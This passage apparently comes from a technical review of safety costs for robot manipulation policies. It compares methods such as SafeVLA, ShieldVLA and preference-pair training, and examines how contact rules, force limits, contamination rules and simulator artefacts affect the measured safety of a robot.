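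Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains the same starting model for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the cost from the reward at a fixed weight of 1. They set SafeVLA's budget for each task at 20% of the cost FLaRe reached. The table gives the success rate and average total cost per run.

| Task | FLaRe | Fixed weight | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
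| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The fixed weight was too strong for the combined task, where success fell by more than 15 percentage points, and too weak for the pick-up task, where the total cost did not fall. The adjustable multiplier gave higher success and lower cost than the fixed weight in all three tasks. Another table in the paper gives higher costs for SafeVLA, 1.2 for picking up and 9.0 for the combined task, but still far below those of the other methods.

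The paper summarizes these results as an 83.58% improvement in safety, which matches the drop in the sum of the three costs. About 94% of FLaRe's total comes from the robot hitting things on its forbidden list, so the improvement mostly reflects fewer of those collisions. The pick-up task is more relevant to manipulation, and its object cost fell from 1.55 to 0.13 per run, compared with 0.28 for the fixed weight.

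Setting the budget as a share of another policy's cost is convenient, but it gives the loosest limit to the task where that policy's cost was highest. For the combined task, the budget is 8.7 units per run, which is too high for a real kitchen. Zhang and colleagues tried other budgets on the object-finding task. Tightening the budget from 50% to 20% of FLaRe's cost reduced the measured cost from 5.9 to 1.9 and left success almost unchanged. At 10%, the cost fell to 1.2 and success fell to 82.2%, the same as FLaRe's. In that task, at least, most of the harm could be avoided without reducing success.

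The improvement also depended partly on how the rooms looked. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of surfaces such as walls and floors, the cost of the combined task rose from 9.0 to 15.3. Hu and colleagues object more broadly that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective and enforces no boundary while the robot is running. Zhang and colleagues agree that a real robot would also need outside protection, such as physical barriers or filters.

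Constrained methods that learn by direct trial and error also have to cause violations before they can learn to avoid them, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive with real glasses. *SafeDojo* criticizes them for this, and it is one reason the paper trains on a video model's predictions instead.

### Fragile collections and unstable objects

The later version of SafeVLA looks for particular hazards. Its project page, *SafeVLA*, lists corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment. The last three concern contact with objects most directly.

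A fragile collection is a group of objects that stand close together, such as bottles on a bathroom shelf. The program finds these groups from the positions of movable objects, using thresholds for how densely they stand and how many there are. A step is unsafe if there is contact with a member of a group that has changed state, for example by falling over. The test doesn't consider what objects are made of, so it includes a group of plastic cups but not a single wine glass.

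The rule is hard to apply when the target belongs to the group. Suppose "contact" means contact with the robot, and the robot lifts one bottle and its neighbours fall. If the program excludes the target, it misses the harm, because the robot is touching only the bottle in its gripper. Including the target catches the harm but also flags a clean lift, since the robot is touching a bottle that has moved. The paper's written definition avoids both errors by requiring damage to the other items in the group, so the program should test whether the neighbours changed while the robot was handling the target.

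A critical point is an object in an unstable position, such as a knife balanced on the edge of a table. To find critical points, the program gives every object a tiny push in a random direction, lets the simulation run for a while, and marks the objects that move too far. It then restores the scene. If the robot later disturbs a marked object, even by bumping the table, that step counts as unsafe. This measures an object's tolerance by experiment instead of relying on a label, although only a simulator can undo the push.

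The program has a list of dangerous equipment, including gas canisters and saws, and flags contact with any listed item that has changed state.

Each violation adds the same cost, whether the robot breaks a vase or nudges a cup. Zhang and colleagues call this a simplification and plan to weight the costs by severity. When harm unfolds over several steps, they assign the cost to the last step. If a bumped bottle wobbles for a second before it falls, the cost appears at the fall, and the learning algorithm has to link it to the earlier bump.

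### Applying the penalty only near danger

A single multiplier applies to the whole run, so the safety term affects training even when the arm is far from anything breakable. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026) argues that this leaves policies either too cautious or unsafe. Its method decides for each state whether to train for the task or for safety.

It starts with a safety margin $\ell$, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from then on:

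$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\ell(s_t).$$

This value depends on the worst moment, whereas a cost total adds up every moment. An arm moving slowly 10 cm from a glass has a positive value because it can still stop. An arm moving fast 1 cm away has a negative value, even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

If the critic's estimate is above a small threshold, the program trains the policy on task reward alone. Otherwise, it leaves out the reward and changes the policy's action in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. A multiplier similar to SafeVLA's still adjusts the strength of the safety training, but only in these low-estimate states.

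The margin comes from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which rates each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The program calibrates these ratings against one yes-or-no label per run for whether anything unsafe happened. After training, the robot doesn't need the vision-language model or the critic.

Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated environments. They counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any violations.

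| Environment | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 22%, cost 2.7 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| Driving a wheeled robot indoors | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Finding an object in a house | 59%, cost 1.8 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Finding and picking up an object | 34%, cost 9.0 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
| Reaching past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

Success rises by 13 percentage points on average. The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%, but averaging the reductions in the table gives about 47%, and comparing total costs gives 55%. The reduction is substantial by any of these calculations.

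SafeVLA reports finding the object in 86.5% of runs, compared with 59% under the stricter definition of success used here. If the two sets of runs are comparable, about a third of the successes SafeVLA reports included at least one violation. Under the stricter definition, a method with fewer violations also gets a higher success rate even if it completes no more tasks.

These results are stronger evidence about avoiding obstacles than about handling objects. The arm in the last row only has to reach a point without hitting a cylinder, so it needs no contact. Only the fetching task requires the robot to pick something up.

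On the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi also tested the same critic as an ordinary penalty in every state. Success was 33%, compared with 54% when the critic switched between the two kinds of training. This suggests that the switching itself helps, at least for driving.

They also replaced the graded margin with a yes-or-no collision signal. Success fell from 54% to 31% on the wheeled robot and from 45% to 25% on the reaching arm, and cost also fell. They explain that a signal that changes only at the moment of collision gives the critic no information about distance, so the critic flags danger too early and keeps the policy away from safe states. On the fetching task, however, the yes-or-no signal had a higher success rate than the graded one, 60% to 49%, so the pattern may not hold for manipulation.

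### Learning from pairs of successful runs

Fan and colleagues used their SafeVLA-Bench rules to improve a policy without setting a weight or a budget. They ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting positions, spread across ten simulated tasks of moving a bowl to a plate. Of the 1,600 runs, 1,577 completed the task, but 202 of those broke a safety rule, almost always by moving a bystander object more than 5 mm.

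They then paired safe and unsafe successes that began from the same position, which gave 607 pairs. A method called direct preference optimization trains the policy to favour the safe run $e^{+}$ over the unsafe run $e^{-}$ by minimizing

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big\{\beta\big[(L(e^{+})-L_0(e^{+}))-(L(e^{-})-L_0(e^{-}))\big]\big\}\Big)+\kappa\,L(e^{+}).$$

$L$ measures how poorly the policy predicts the movements in a run, and $L_0$ is the same measure for a frozen copy of the original policy. The first part falls when the policy improves on the copy's predictions more for the safe run than for the unsafe one. The last part keeps the policy close to the safe run. The settings $\beta$ and $\kappa$ control the strength of each part.

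The table compares the results on 200 new starting positions with those of ordinary imitation on selected runs.

| Training | Success | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original π0.5) | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| Imitating random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitating random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Imitating safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 99.5% | 88.0% |
| Preference pairs, average of three training runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

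The three training runs reached 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5%, so the average is a better guide than the best result. All three improved on the original policy, but the weakest had only seven more safe trials out of 200. Each training run took 53 minutes on one graphics processor.

Imitating safe runs helped less, probably because the policy already behaved safely most of the time. A pair gives the policy something more specific to learn, which is how a safe run differs from an unsafe one with the same start and outcome. Because both runs complete the task, a run in which the robot does nothing can never be the preferred example.

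The method can only teach behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. From some starting positions every success was unsafe, so 32 of the 202 unsafe successes had no safe run to pair with. Fan and colleagues studied one policy on one set of tasks. Nearly all the violations were displaced objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether pairs could teach a robot to use less force.

### Inaction and damage through permitted pairs

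A trained policy can satisfy a contact cost without being useful or safe. Suppose the designer of the jar task forgets to put finger-jar contact on the allowlist, and each unlisted pair costs 1 unit per step. Run A then costs 60 against a budget of 10, so the multiplier rises until leaving the jar alone gives a higher penalized return than delivering it. An engineer who sees the multiplier climb as the success rate drops to zero should check the allowlist before changing the learning algorithm.

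Low cost can therefore be misleading when success is also low. In Tayal and Nambi's tests, an earlier method called VisionCBF had the lowest cost on the object-finding task, 1.2 per run, but it succeeded in only 24% of runs. The model with no safety training succeeded in 45%.

Starting from a policy that can already do the task reduces this risk, as Ni and colleagues found when they added their displacement penalty late. SafeVLA's robot has a command that ends the run, so it could have avoided further cost by giving up. Its success rate rose instead, perhaps because it started with a competent policy and because the cost didn't penalize picking up objects.

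The opposite failure occurs when contact between a pair that the list permits causes damage. The force band applies no penalty between 5 and 25 N, so it does not favour a grip of 10 N over one of 24 N. A firmer grip lets the arm move faster without dropping the jar, so if the reward favours speed, training will tend to push the force towards the limit. Forces vary more on a real arm than in simulation, and a grip that averages 24 N will often exceed 25 N. A small penalty starting at 20 N would leave some room for error.

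Preference pairs can make this failure worse if the safety rules are too coarse. For example, a robot might deliver a paper cup in two runs, crushing it with 150 N but disturbing nothing else in the first, and holding it gently but nudging a bowl by 6 mm in the second. Under SafeVLA-Bench's limits of 200 N and 5 mm, the first run can count as safe and the second as unsafe, and training on that pair would then teach the robot to crush the cup.

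## Checking where the cost draws the line

A policy's cost can be high because the policy handles objects badly, because the cost penalizes contact that the task needs, or because the simulator computed a contact that never took place. The total does not distinguish these cases, so an engineer has to check the cost as well as the policy. Most published examples come from benchmarks that score recorded runs against safety rules, but a term in a training cost can have the same faults.

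### Replaying human demonstrations

A good cost should be close to zero on successful human demonstrations, which include the contact that the task requires. Huang and colleagues ran this check on SafeManip by counting how often human demonstrations and robot policy runs broke a rule that applied to them.

| Benchmark | Rules broken by demonstrations | Rules broken by policies |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | 0.73% | 6.6% |
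| LIBERO | 0.10% | 0.8% |

The policies broke the rules eight to nine times as often as the demonstrations did. Rules that penalized necessary contact would also penalize the demonstrations, so the gap suggests that most violations come from how the policies move. The comparison with policies matters because a rule that never fires would also give a low rate on demonstrations. Huang and colleagues would have distrusted a rate of exactly zero on the demonstrations, since human operators sometimes clip a cabinet or set an object down hard.

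When the cost penalizes a careful demonstration, the contact record helps locate the error. If the cost penalizes the same pair, such as the held mug and the shelf, in every demonstration, the allowlist is probably missing that pair. If the list permits the pair but the force is often just outside its band, the band is probably too narrow. A penalty that appears with only one kind of object suggests that the object's tag or limit is wrong, and one that appears only as the phase changes suggests that the switch is badly timed.

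Most of the violations in SafeManip's demonstrations involved forbidden contact or contamination. RoboCasa offers no way to sanitize the gripper after it touches raw food and before it touches something clean. Some scenes also start with raw food already touching a board or plate. A robot that copies the demonstration exactly can therefore break the contamination rule unavoidably, and Huang and colleagues attribute these violations to the benchmark instead of the policy. If the same rule were used in a training cost, it would penalize the robot for doing the task at all.

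### Asking people to judge the flags

Huang and colleagues then had a person review all 81 violations in the demonstrations and 19 cases where the program had found none. The reviewer watched the original video beside a reconstruction from the simulator, with a timeline of the signals behind each verdict. The reviewer could mark each verdict as confirmed, disputed, unsure or unverifiable, and confirmed all 100.

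This is strong evidence against false alarms on demonstrations, because the audit covered every flag. It is weaker evidence about policies, whose failed grasps and repeated collisions may cause errors that careful human movements do not. The reviewer could also see the program's result and explanation, which may have made agreement more likely.

The audit provides little evidence about missed violations. Even if the 19 cases were a random sample, 19 correct verdicts would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 15%. Demonstrations also contain few violations to miss. It would be more informative to review policy runs that the program rated as safe, or to script runs with known faults, such as a forearm leaning on a wine glass, and check that the cost rises.

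A confirmed flag also doesn't mean the policy is at fault, as the contamination rule shows. Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether the contact happened as recorded and whether it was harmful and avoidable. If the contact did not happen, the simulator or the program's signals are wrong. If it happened but was harmless or necessary, the fault is in the list, band or tag.

### Varying the tolerances

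An engineer can also change one threshold at a time and rescore the same recordings. Huang and colleagues did this for seven thresholds and compared the results with the 100 audited verdicts. Six of the thresholds made no difference anywhere in the ranges they tried.

The exception was the tolerance, which is how long a forbidden contact may last before it counts as a violation. Agreement with the reviewer stayed at 100% for tolerances up to 20 frames, or one second, and fell to 75% at 40 frames. Raising the tolerance can only remove violations, so the 40-frame setting must have missed 25 violations that the reviewer had confirmed.

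A tolerance of two seconds is therefore too lenient for these rules, but the test can't show that one second is right. The program had already flagged all the audited violations with the 20-frame tolerance. They would not include a harmful contact lasting half a second, so the audit can't measure the benefit of a stricter tolerance that would catch it. The audit also had only 19 cases of no violation, so it could miss many of the false alarms that a stricter tolerance might cause.

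The contact durations don't have a natural cutoff either, since they tailed off smoothly without a gap between brief and long contacts. Huang and colleagues chose 20 frames because it was the 90th percentile of the durations they measured. To find a better-supported limit, reviewers could judge contacts of many lengths without knowing which ones the program had flagged.

A threshold that makes no difference on demonstrations may still matter for policies, which come close to the limits more often. In SafeVLA-Bench, for example, the share of policy runs that count as safe depends heavily on the force limit.

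### Counting successes that break a rule

The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all trials in which the robot completes the task and also breaks a safety rule. Fan and colleagues measured it for 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90% of trials, yet 18% to 28% of all their trials, successful or failed, were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a safety rule in 38% to 56% of its successful trials.

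The success-but-unsafe rate can make a weak policy look safe, because a policy that rarely succeeds has few successes that could be counted as unsafe. Three of the RoboCasa-365 policies are examples.

| Policy | Success | Success-but-unsafe rate | Share of successes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 38% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 26.3% | 56% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 37.7% | 46% |

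Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has three times the success-but-unsafe rate of π0, but its successes are only moderately more likely to be unsafe. Its trials are somewhat safer overall, with no violation in 50.1% of them compared with 44.1% for π0. Across 18,000 runs on the two benchmarks, 58% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful ones.

A high rate can come from the policy or from the rule. Comparing several policies with careful demonstrations narrows down the cause.

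| Demonstrations | Policies | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Often break the rule | Most break it | The list, band or tag |
| Rarely break it | One breaks it much more than the others | That policy |
| Rarely break it | Most break it | Habits the policies share, such as moving too fast |
| Never break it | None break it | Whether the rule can fire at all |

Fan and colleagues' breakdown by rule shows a likely fault in one policy. On LIBERO-Object, the arm touched itself in 13.0% of OpenVLA-7B's runs, while no other policy exceeded 3.0%. All 18 policies used the same simulated robot and the same rule, so neither is likely to explain the difference.

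Excess force on LIBERO-Goal is harder to interpret. Every policy exceeded 200 N in 15.0% to 30.5% of runs there. The policies may all be too rough, or the limit may be unsuitable for those tasks. Scoring demonstrations of the same tasks would help show which. On a few tasks, even the policy with the fewest violations usually breaks a rule when it succeeds, which makes the task or the rule a more likely cause.

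A rule that is never triggered also needs checking. On LIBERO, no policy broke the rule against letting a held object slip, but slipping or early drops accounted for all four unsafe successes on the real low-cost arm.

The rule's definition may explain the difference. A held object breaks the rule only if it drops more than 2 cm below a baseline height. If that baseline is the object's resting height before the lift, an object lifted 20 cm could slide 10 cm through the fingers without breaking the rule, and one lifted from a flat table could hardly ever break it. The zero may therefore reflect a faulty rule rather than a firm grip.

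Other rules never fire because the scene contains nothing that could trigger them. This is true of six of SafeManip's 20 rules on LIBERO, which has no taps, push buttons or raw food. Huang and colleagues divide violations by the number of times a situation triggered a rule, so rules that never fire don't count as evidence of safety.

### Checking for inaction

A policy can have a low cost because it does very little. Fan and colleagues checked for this by looking at whether the robot had touched anything in failed runs that broke no rule. In 70 of the 81 combinations of a policy and a set of tasks, the robot made contact in every one of those runs. In the worst combination, it touched nothing in 7.2% of them. Leaving out all runs without contact changed the share of safe runs by at most 3.8 percentage points.

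Complete inaction therefore does not explain the safety scores. The test is lenient, though, because a robot that brushes the counter and then stops counts as active.

SafeManip has a stricter measure called coverage, which is the number of different rules a run triggers divided by the number that demonstrations of the same task trigger. For example, grasping an object triggers the rule that the grasp must stay stable. A robot that stalls before the grasp has low coverage, so its lack of violations is weak evidence that it is safe.

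Counting all triggers would be misleading, because policies that often fail also retry, regrasp and bump into things. Huang and colleagues found that policies with higher success triggered rules fewer times in total (correlation with success −0.97) but had higher coverage (+0.98).

They also tried telling a robot to be safe by adding either a short safety prompt or a long list of safety rules to the instructions for a version of GR00T N1.5.

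| Instructions | Success | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 43.9% | 71.8% |
| Short safety prompt | 26.4% | 69.4% |
| Long safety prompt | 6.9% | 65.1% |

The long prompt eliminated 84% of the successes but only 9% of the unsafe runs. An engineer who looked only at violations would see a small improvement and miss that the robot now rarely succeeded. Elsewhere the paper reports different figures for this model, 54.7% success and violations in 35.5% of runs, so the differences between the prompts are more informative than the absolute rates.

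Low cost and low coverage together can mean either that the policy is incapable or that the cost penalizes the first touch the task requires. Replaying demonstrations helps to tell which.

### Looking for contacts the simulator invented

All these checks rely on the simulator's contact record. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the record can contain contacts that never happened. In one run on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. Within a single 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

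The SimuGuard tool records the simulation at every physics step and flags any object that suddenly speeds up when it touches something. It then checks for two ordinary explanations. A falling object stays flagged only if its speed is more than 1.5 times what the drop would produce. If the robot was pushing the object with another one, such as a basket, it stays flagged only if it moves at least 1.5 times as fast as the one pushing it. Whatever is still flagged is a possible contact artefact.

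SimuGuard can also replay a run exactly and change one simulator setting just before the suspected artefact. The robot's recorded actions stay the same, so a different outcome must come from the changed setting. For about 0.3 seconds, the main correction limited how fast the engine could push the thrown object out of an overlap. As a control, Zhou and colleagues applied the same limit to 133 runs without an artefact, and no outcome changed.

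The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1, the physics engine that RoboTwin uses. The engine treats very small triangles as if they had no area, which can make it miscalculate the distance to a thin wall. In the can task, it reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm, although the two pieces were typically 15 mm apart in the traced cases. Removing 21.5 mm of overlap in one step requires a speed of about 5.4 m/s. With the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX, all 20 recomputed false contacts disappeared, and four real ones remained.

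On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of the 44 failures by a policy called LingBot-VA contained an artefact. The correction changed how LingBot-VA compared with another policy, HyVLA.

| How the runs were scored | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Flagged runs replayed with the speed limit | 87.3% | 91.0% |
| Flagged runs dropped | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| New runs with the smaller threshold | 98.0% | 94.0% |

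Dropping the flagged runs reverses the ranking of the two policies, but replaying them does not. Dropping them also removes 59 of LingBot-VA's 260 runs and 10 of HyVLA's 100, and these may not have been equally difficult. In 200 further runs with the smaller threshold, HyVLA succeeded in 98%, the same rate as LingBot-VA. The audit therefore casts doubt on HyVLA's original lead but does not show that LingBot-VA is better.

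Zhou and colleagues also compared five models' results in simulation with their results on a real robot. The rank correlation rose from 0.40 in the original simulator to 0.97 in the repaired one. However, each model had only 30 real trials, and the top four were within four successes of one another.

These results concern task success, but the same errors can distort a contact cost. A bystander object thrown across the room by such an error would add a large displacement penalty, and training might teach the robot to avoid thin-walled containers. In one run of LIBERO, which uses a different engine, MuJoCo, the simulator reported a force of 412 N and an overlap of 243 mm between a mug and part of a microwave, although its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. Under SafeVLA-Bench's 200 N limit, that false contact would count as a severe violation by the policy.

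Errors can also occur before the policy acts. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting positions, objects extend up to 38 mm into the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes them out, and they settle before the robot moves. A cost that measured displacement from the stored positions would penalize the robot for this movement, so the program should start measuring only after everything has settled.

SimuGuard's flags still need human review. Five engineers judged clips from the can task without knowing which ones the tool had flagged, and found implausible motion in 37 of 40 flagged clips and none of 20 unflagged ones. But on two other benchmarks, only 26% of flags (RoboLab) and 30% of flags (RoboDojo) were real artefacts.

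SimuGuard found artefacts in only two of 400 LIBERO runs, far too few to explain the 12.2% of LIBERO runs that exceeded SafeVLA-Bench's force limit. But SimuGuard detects objects that suddenly move, so it could miss a false force between the arm and a fixed cabinet. An engineer checking a force cost should also compare the reported overlap with the actual distance between the two shapes whenever the force exceeds its limit.

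## Why the boundary remains disputed

On some tasks, every policy that researchers have tested breaks a safety rule in some of its successful runs. For each of the 58 simulated tasks in SafeVLA-Bench, Fan and colleagues found the policy whose successful runs broke a rule least often. On 26 of the tasks, even that policy broke a rule in some of its successful runs. The share was at least a fifth on 15 tasks and above half on four.

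| Task | Share of successes that broke a rule, best policy |
|---|---|
| Move an item from a drawer to the counter | 100% |
| Twist a knob (LIBERO) | 89.5% |
| Move an item from the counter to a cabinet | 76.7% |
| Turn on a microwave | 57.1% |

On the drawer task, every policy broke a rule each time it succeeded. The limits may be too strict for any policy to complete the task without breaking them, in which case a cost based on them would penalize necessary contact. Alternatively, all the policies may be too rough. Fan and colleagues say the figure "exposes rather than settles" this question.

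The knob task, like the microwave button, suggests that the policies are rough or the simulator is faulty. Most of its violations must be forces above 200 N, because the other applicable rules, on joint torque and self-contact, account for almost none of the unsafe successes in that set of tasks.

A fault that all the policies share is weak evidence about what is possible, because they learn in similar ways. Fan and colleagues point out that nothing in the policies' current training penalizes an unsafe path to the goal. The measure can also err in the other direction. If a weak policy succeeds only once and happens to break no rule, the task scores zero, even if every other policy's successes are unsafe.

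### "Required" depends on the alternatives

Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and a jar. The robot can nudge the glass aside and reach the jar in 6 seconds, or go around it in 12. The nudge is necessary if the time limit is 10 seconds, but not if it is 15. If a more agile arm could go around in 8 seconds, the nudge would be unnecessary under both limits, even though the task and the glass are the same.

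The alternatives also depend on what the robot's hand is doing. In *Beyond the End-Effector*, Huang, Seita and Bıyık (2026) had an arm press or push things with its links while its hand did another job, such as holding a cup upright. A person first demonstrates the contact with a bare hand. The program then searches for a link, a point on that link's surface and a set of joint angles that reproduce the contact without disturbing the hand's job. Across four tasks on a real arm, this method succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 33% for one that learns the position of the touching link directly.

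An allowlist that permits only finger contact would penalize those successes. Adding the forearm and the drawer to the list doesn't fully solve the problem, because the program may use the elbow next time. The robot could also have put the cup down and closed the drawer with its fingers, so forearm contact is necessary only if the cup has to stay in the hand.

The best reply is to specify the alternatives in the definition. An engineer can check whether contact is "required for this arm, within 10 seconds, without putting down the cup" by searching for another way to do the task. The label then has to change when the robot improves. A rule that lets the whole arm make contact could also include a condition on the cup, but that condition needs a numerical limit too. One example in *Beyond the End-Effector* keeps the gripper within 25° of upright, while SafeVLA-Bench counts a violation once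 a held object tilts by 15°.

### Light contact as a help

Some researchers think light contact needs no justification. In *Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing*, Jain, Killpack and colleagues (2013) assume that forces below some value carry no penalty, even among glassware on a shelf, and they think few situations call for strict avoidance. Their controller needs an arm with soft joints and pressure-sensitive skin. At each step, it moves the hand towards the goal while trying to keep every contact force below a "don't care" threshold.

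In 2,420 simulated trials, an arm reached among up to 20 fixed and 20 movable cylinders, with a force threshold of 5 N. It reached the goal on the first attempt in 78.6% of trials, compared with 30.5% for a simpler controller, and its highest contact force averaged 13.3 N, compared with 72.0 N. The simpler controller also allowed contact, but it used the skin only to stop at 100 N. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of controlling force, but is weaker evidence for the advantage of allowing contact.

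The argument for allowing contact is that contact-free paths run out as clutter increases. IMPACT's low success rate without pushing supports this. In another test, Jain and colleagues had a real robot push through plastic leaves that hid blocks of wood from a camera. Their controller reached three of five goals and never exceeded 15 N in 20 attempts, while a simpler controller reached one goal and exceeded 15 N in 19 attempts.

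Leaves spring back, but a wine glass may not. Jain and colleagues showed that their controller could use a lower threshold, 2 N, inside a region labelled "fragile". An empty 150-gram glass weighs about 1.5 N. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, a sideways push of 0.44 N slides it across the table. If its base has a radius of 3.5 cm and the arm pushes 15 cm above the table, it tips at

$$F=\frac{1.47\times 3.5}{15}\approx 0.34\ \text{N}.$$

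The arm could therefore knock the glass over with a sixth of the force that the "fragile" threshold allows. A threshold for light contact has to account for whether an object can fall as well as whether the push can crack it.

The threshold also affects how hard the robot pushes. When Jain and colleagues tried five thresholds on the same 100 simulated trials, the median contact force rose almost linearly with the threshold (a correlation of at least 0.998). Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms may therefore make the robot push harder.

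Contact can also provide information. *No Need to Look!* (2025) describes an arm covered in sensitive skin that finds objects without a camera, first with a rough sweep of the whole arm and then with its hand. Such a robot has to touch an object before it can detect whether the object is fragile, so a semantic tag would come too late for the first touch. The sensible response is to set a very low force limit for anything unidentified, then switch to a limit suited to the object. A list of which parts of the robot may touch things is less useful for robots like those in *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), which hold and reposition objects with any part of the body.

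### Guessing what the robot meant to do

A contact record doesn't show why a robot touched something, so programs infer the robot's intention from its movement. In SafeManip, Huang and colleagues treat the robot as starting to pick up an object once the gripper is within 5 cm of it and has approached it for ten frames, or half a second. The program then checks whether the way to the object is clear. A gripper that passes close to a glass while reaching for a jar could briefly be treated as starting to pick up the glass.

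There is good reason to leave intention out of the penalty for a breakage, because a glass breaks just as easily when the robot meant to touch it. But intention can help predict what will happen on the next run. A robot that plans to move a glass 3 mm will probably move it about 3 mm again, whereas one that clips it by accident may move it 30 mm next time.

An engineer can run the same scene many times to test whether the robot controls its contact, without guessing whether the contact was intended. If a glass moves between 2 and 4 mm in every run, the contact is at least predictable. If it usually stays still but sometimes slides 30 mm, the average movement may be just as small, but the policy is more dangerous.

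### When damage is the task

A robot that cracks an egg, slices a tomato or tears open a packet has to damage its target, so penalizing any contact that causes damage also penalizes success. The simplest remedy is to exempt the target, but then a robot that crushes the egg in its fist also goes unpenalized.

In OopsieVerse, Balaji and colleagues picture an egg as one example of damage from squeezing. If cracking the shell takes the egg's health to zero, the score cannot fall any further, so the program would give the same score whether the robot then drops the contents into the bowl or onto the floor.

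The score for each part of an object could help separate necessary contact from harmful contact. A designer could score the shell and the yolk separately, and stop penalizing damage to the shell while the egg is above the bowl. The yolk, the bowl and the robot would keep their ordinary limits. For slicing, the same approach would allow the knife to damage the tomato but still penalize damage to the tomato from the gripper and any damage to the chopping board.

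Using the intended damage to separate necessary contact from harmful contact works if somebody can describe that damage precisely enough. The instruction "crack the egg" doesn't specify whether a broken yolk is a failure, which depends on whether the cook wants a fried egg or an omelette. The cost function must include this information before the robot starts, and it can't be inferred from the contact record or the material of the egg.

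### Harm without force

A robot lifts raw chicken into a pan and then hands someone a slice of bread. Both contacts are gentle, and the task requires both. The second is harmful only because it comes after the first.

SafeManip's contamination rule captures this order:

$$\Box\Big(\text{Raw}\rightarrow\big[(\neg\text{Clean}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{Sanitized})\ \lor\ \Box\,\neg\text{Clean}\big]\Big).$$

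After touching something raw, the robot must be sanitized before it touches anything clean. The part after $\lor$ ("or") lets a run pass if it ends without any clean contact. Since RoboCasa has no cleaning action, the rule effectively bans the robot from touching anything clean for the rest of the run.

The program stores contamination as spots on surfaces. Another object that touches a spot for more than 20 frames (one second) becomes contaminated, so contamination can pass from raw meat to a cutting board and then to a plate. The gripper becomes contaminated after the same length of contact. From then on, if it touches anything clean for more than a second, that is a violation regardless of force.

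A training cost could use this rule only if the simulator's state recorded what the gripper had touched. The policy would also need access to that record, or a memory of its own, because a camera image of a gripper and a slice of bread may look the same regardless of the order in which the contacts happened. Without either, the policy can't learn when the bread is safe to touch.

The one-second tolerance is hard to defend for hygiene. Huang and colleagues chose it to match their rule for forbidden contact, where it makes sense to allow brief grazes. But a half-second touch of raw chicken is presumably enough to transfer bacteria, and the program would treat the gripper as clean.

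Huang and colleagues exclude contamination from their safe-placement rule so that one dirty touch doesn't count as two kinds of violation. The rule may still affect their totals. In plating and serving tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with 0.06 for all runs, but in most other task groups the successful runs were safer. A robot that gets far enough to serve food has more chances to carry contamination to a clean plate.

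The best response to this difficulty is to add a way to wash the gripper. The robot could then follow the rule and still finish the task, so a violation would be a failure of the policy.

### Four ways to draw the line

The strictest response to these difficulties is to avoid touching anything except the target. Collision-free planners do this, as does the KNOWS filter, which steers the gripper around every other movable object.

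A second position is to judge contact by how much of it an object can tolerate. Ling and colleagues rate each object's tolerance in IMPACT, while Jain and colleagues use a force threshold. Balaji and colleagues take a third position and measure damage instead of contact.

The fourth approach is to ask the people affected, which is most natural when the robot touches a person. *Whole-arm Tactile Sensing for Beneficial and Acceptable Contact During Robotic Assistance* (Grice, Killpack and colleagues) considers robots that help with dressing, feeding and hygiene, and its title allows for contact that helps the person as well as contact the person merely accepts. *TACTIC* (2026) also treats touching a person with the whole arm as part of the task, and includes force in its controller's objective. For household objects, the closest example is IMPACT's study, in which people compared videos of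 different planners.

The positions differ on three simple cases. In the first, the robot's forearm brushes a cushion. In the second, the arm pushes an empty wine glass near its base and moves it 3 mm in the middle of a table. In the third, the robot touches bread after touching raw chicken.

| Position | Cushion | Glass | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid all but the target | Charged | Charged | Free, because both foods are targets |
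| Contact tolerance | Free | Charged by object rating, free by force | Free, because bread tolerates a gentle touch |
| Damage | Free | Free | Free, unless the program models contamination |
| Ask the people affected | Usually free | Depends on the owner | Charged, if they know about the chicken |

The cushion is the easiest case. Only the strictest position penalizes the contact, and it gains nothing in return except simplicity.

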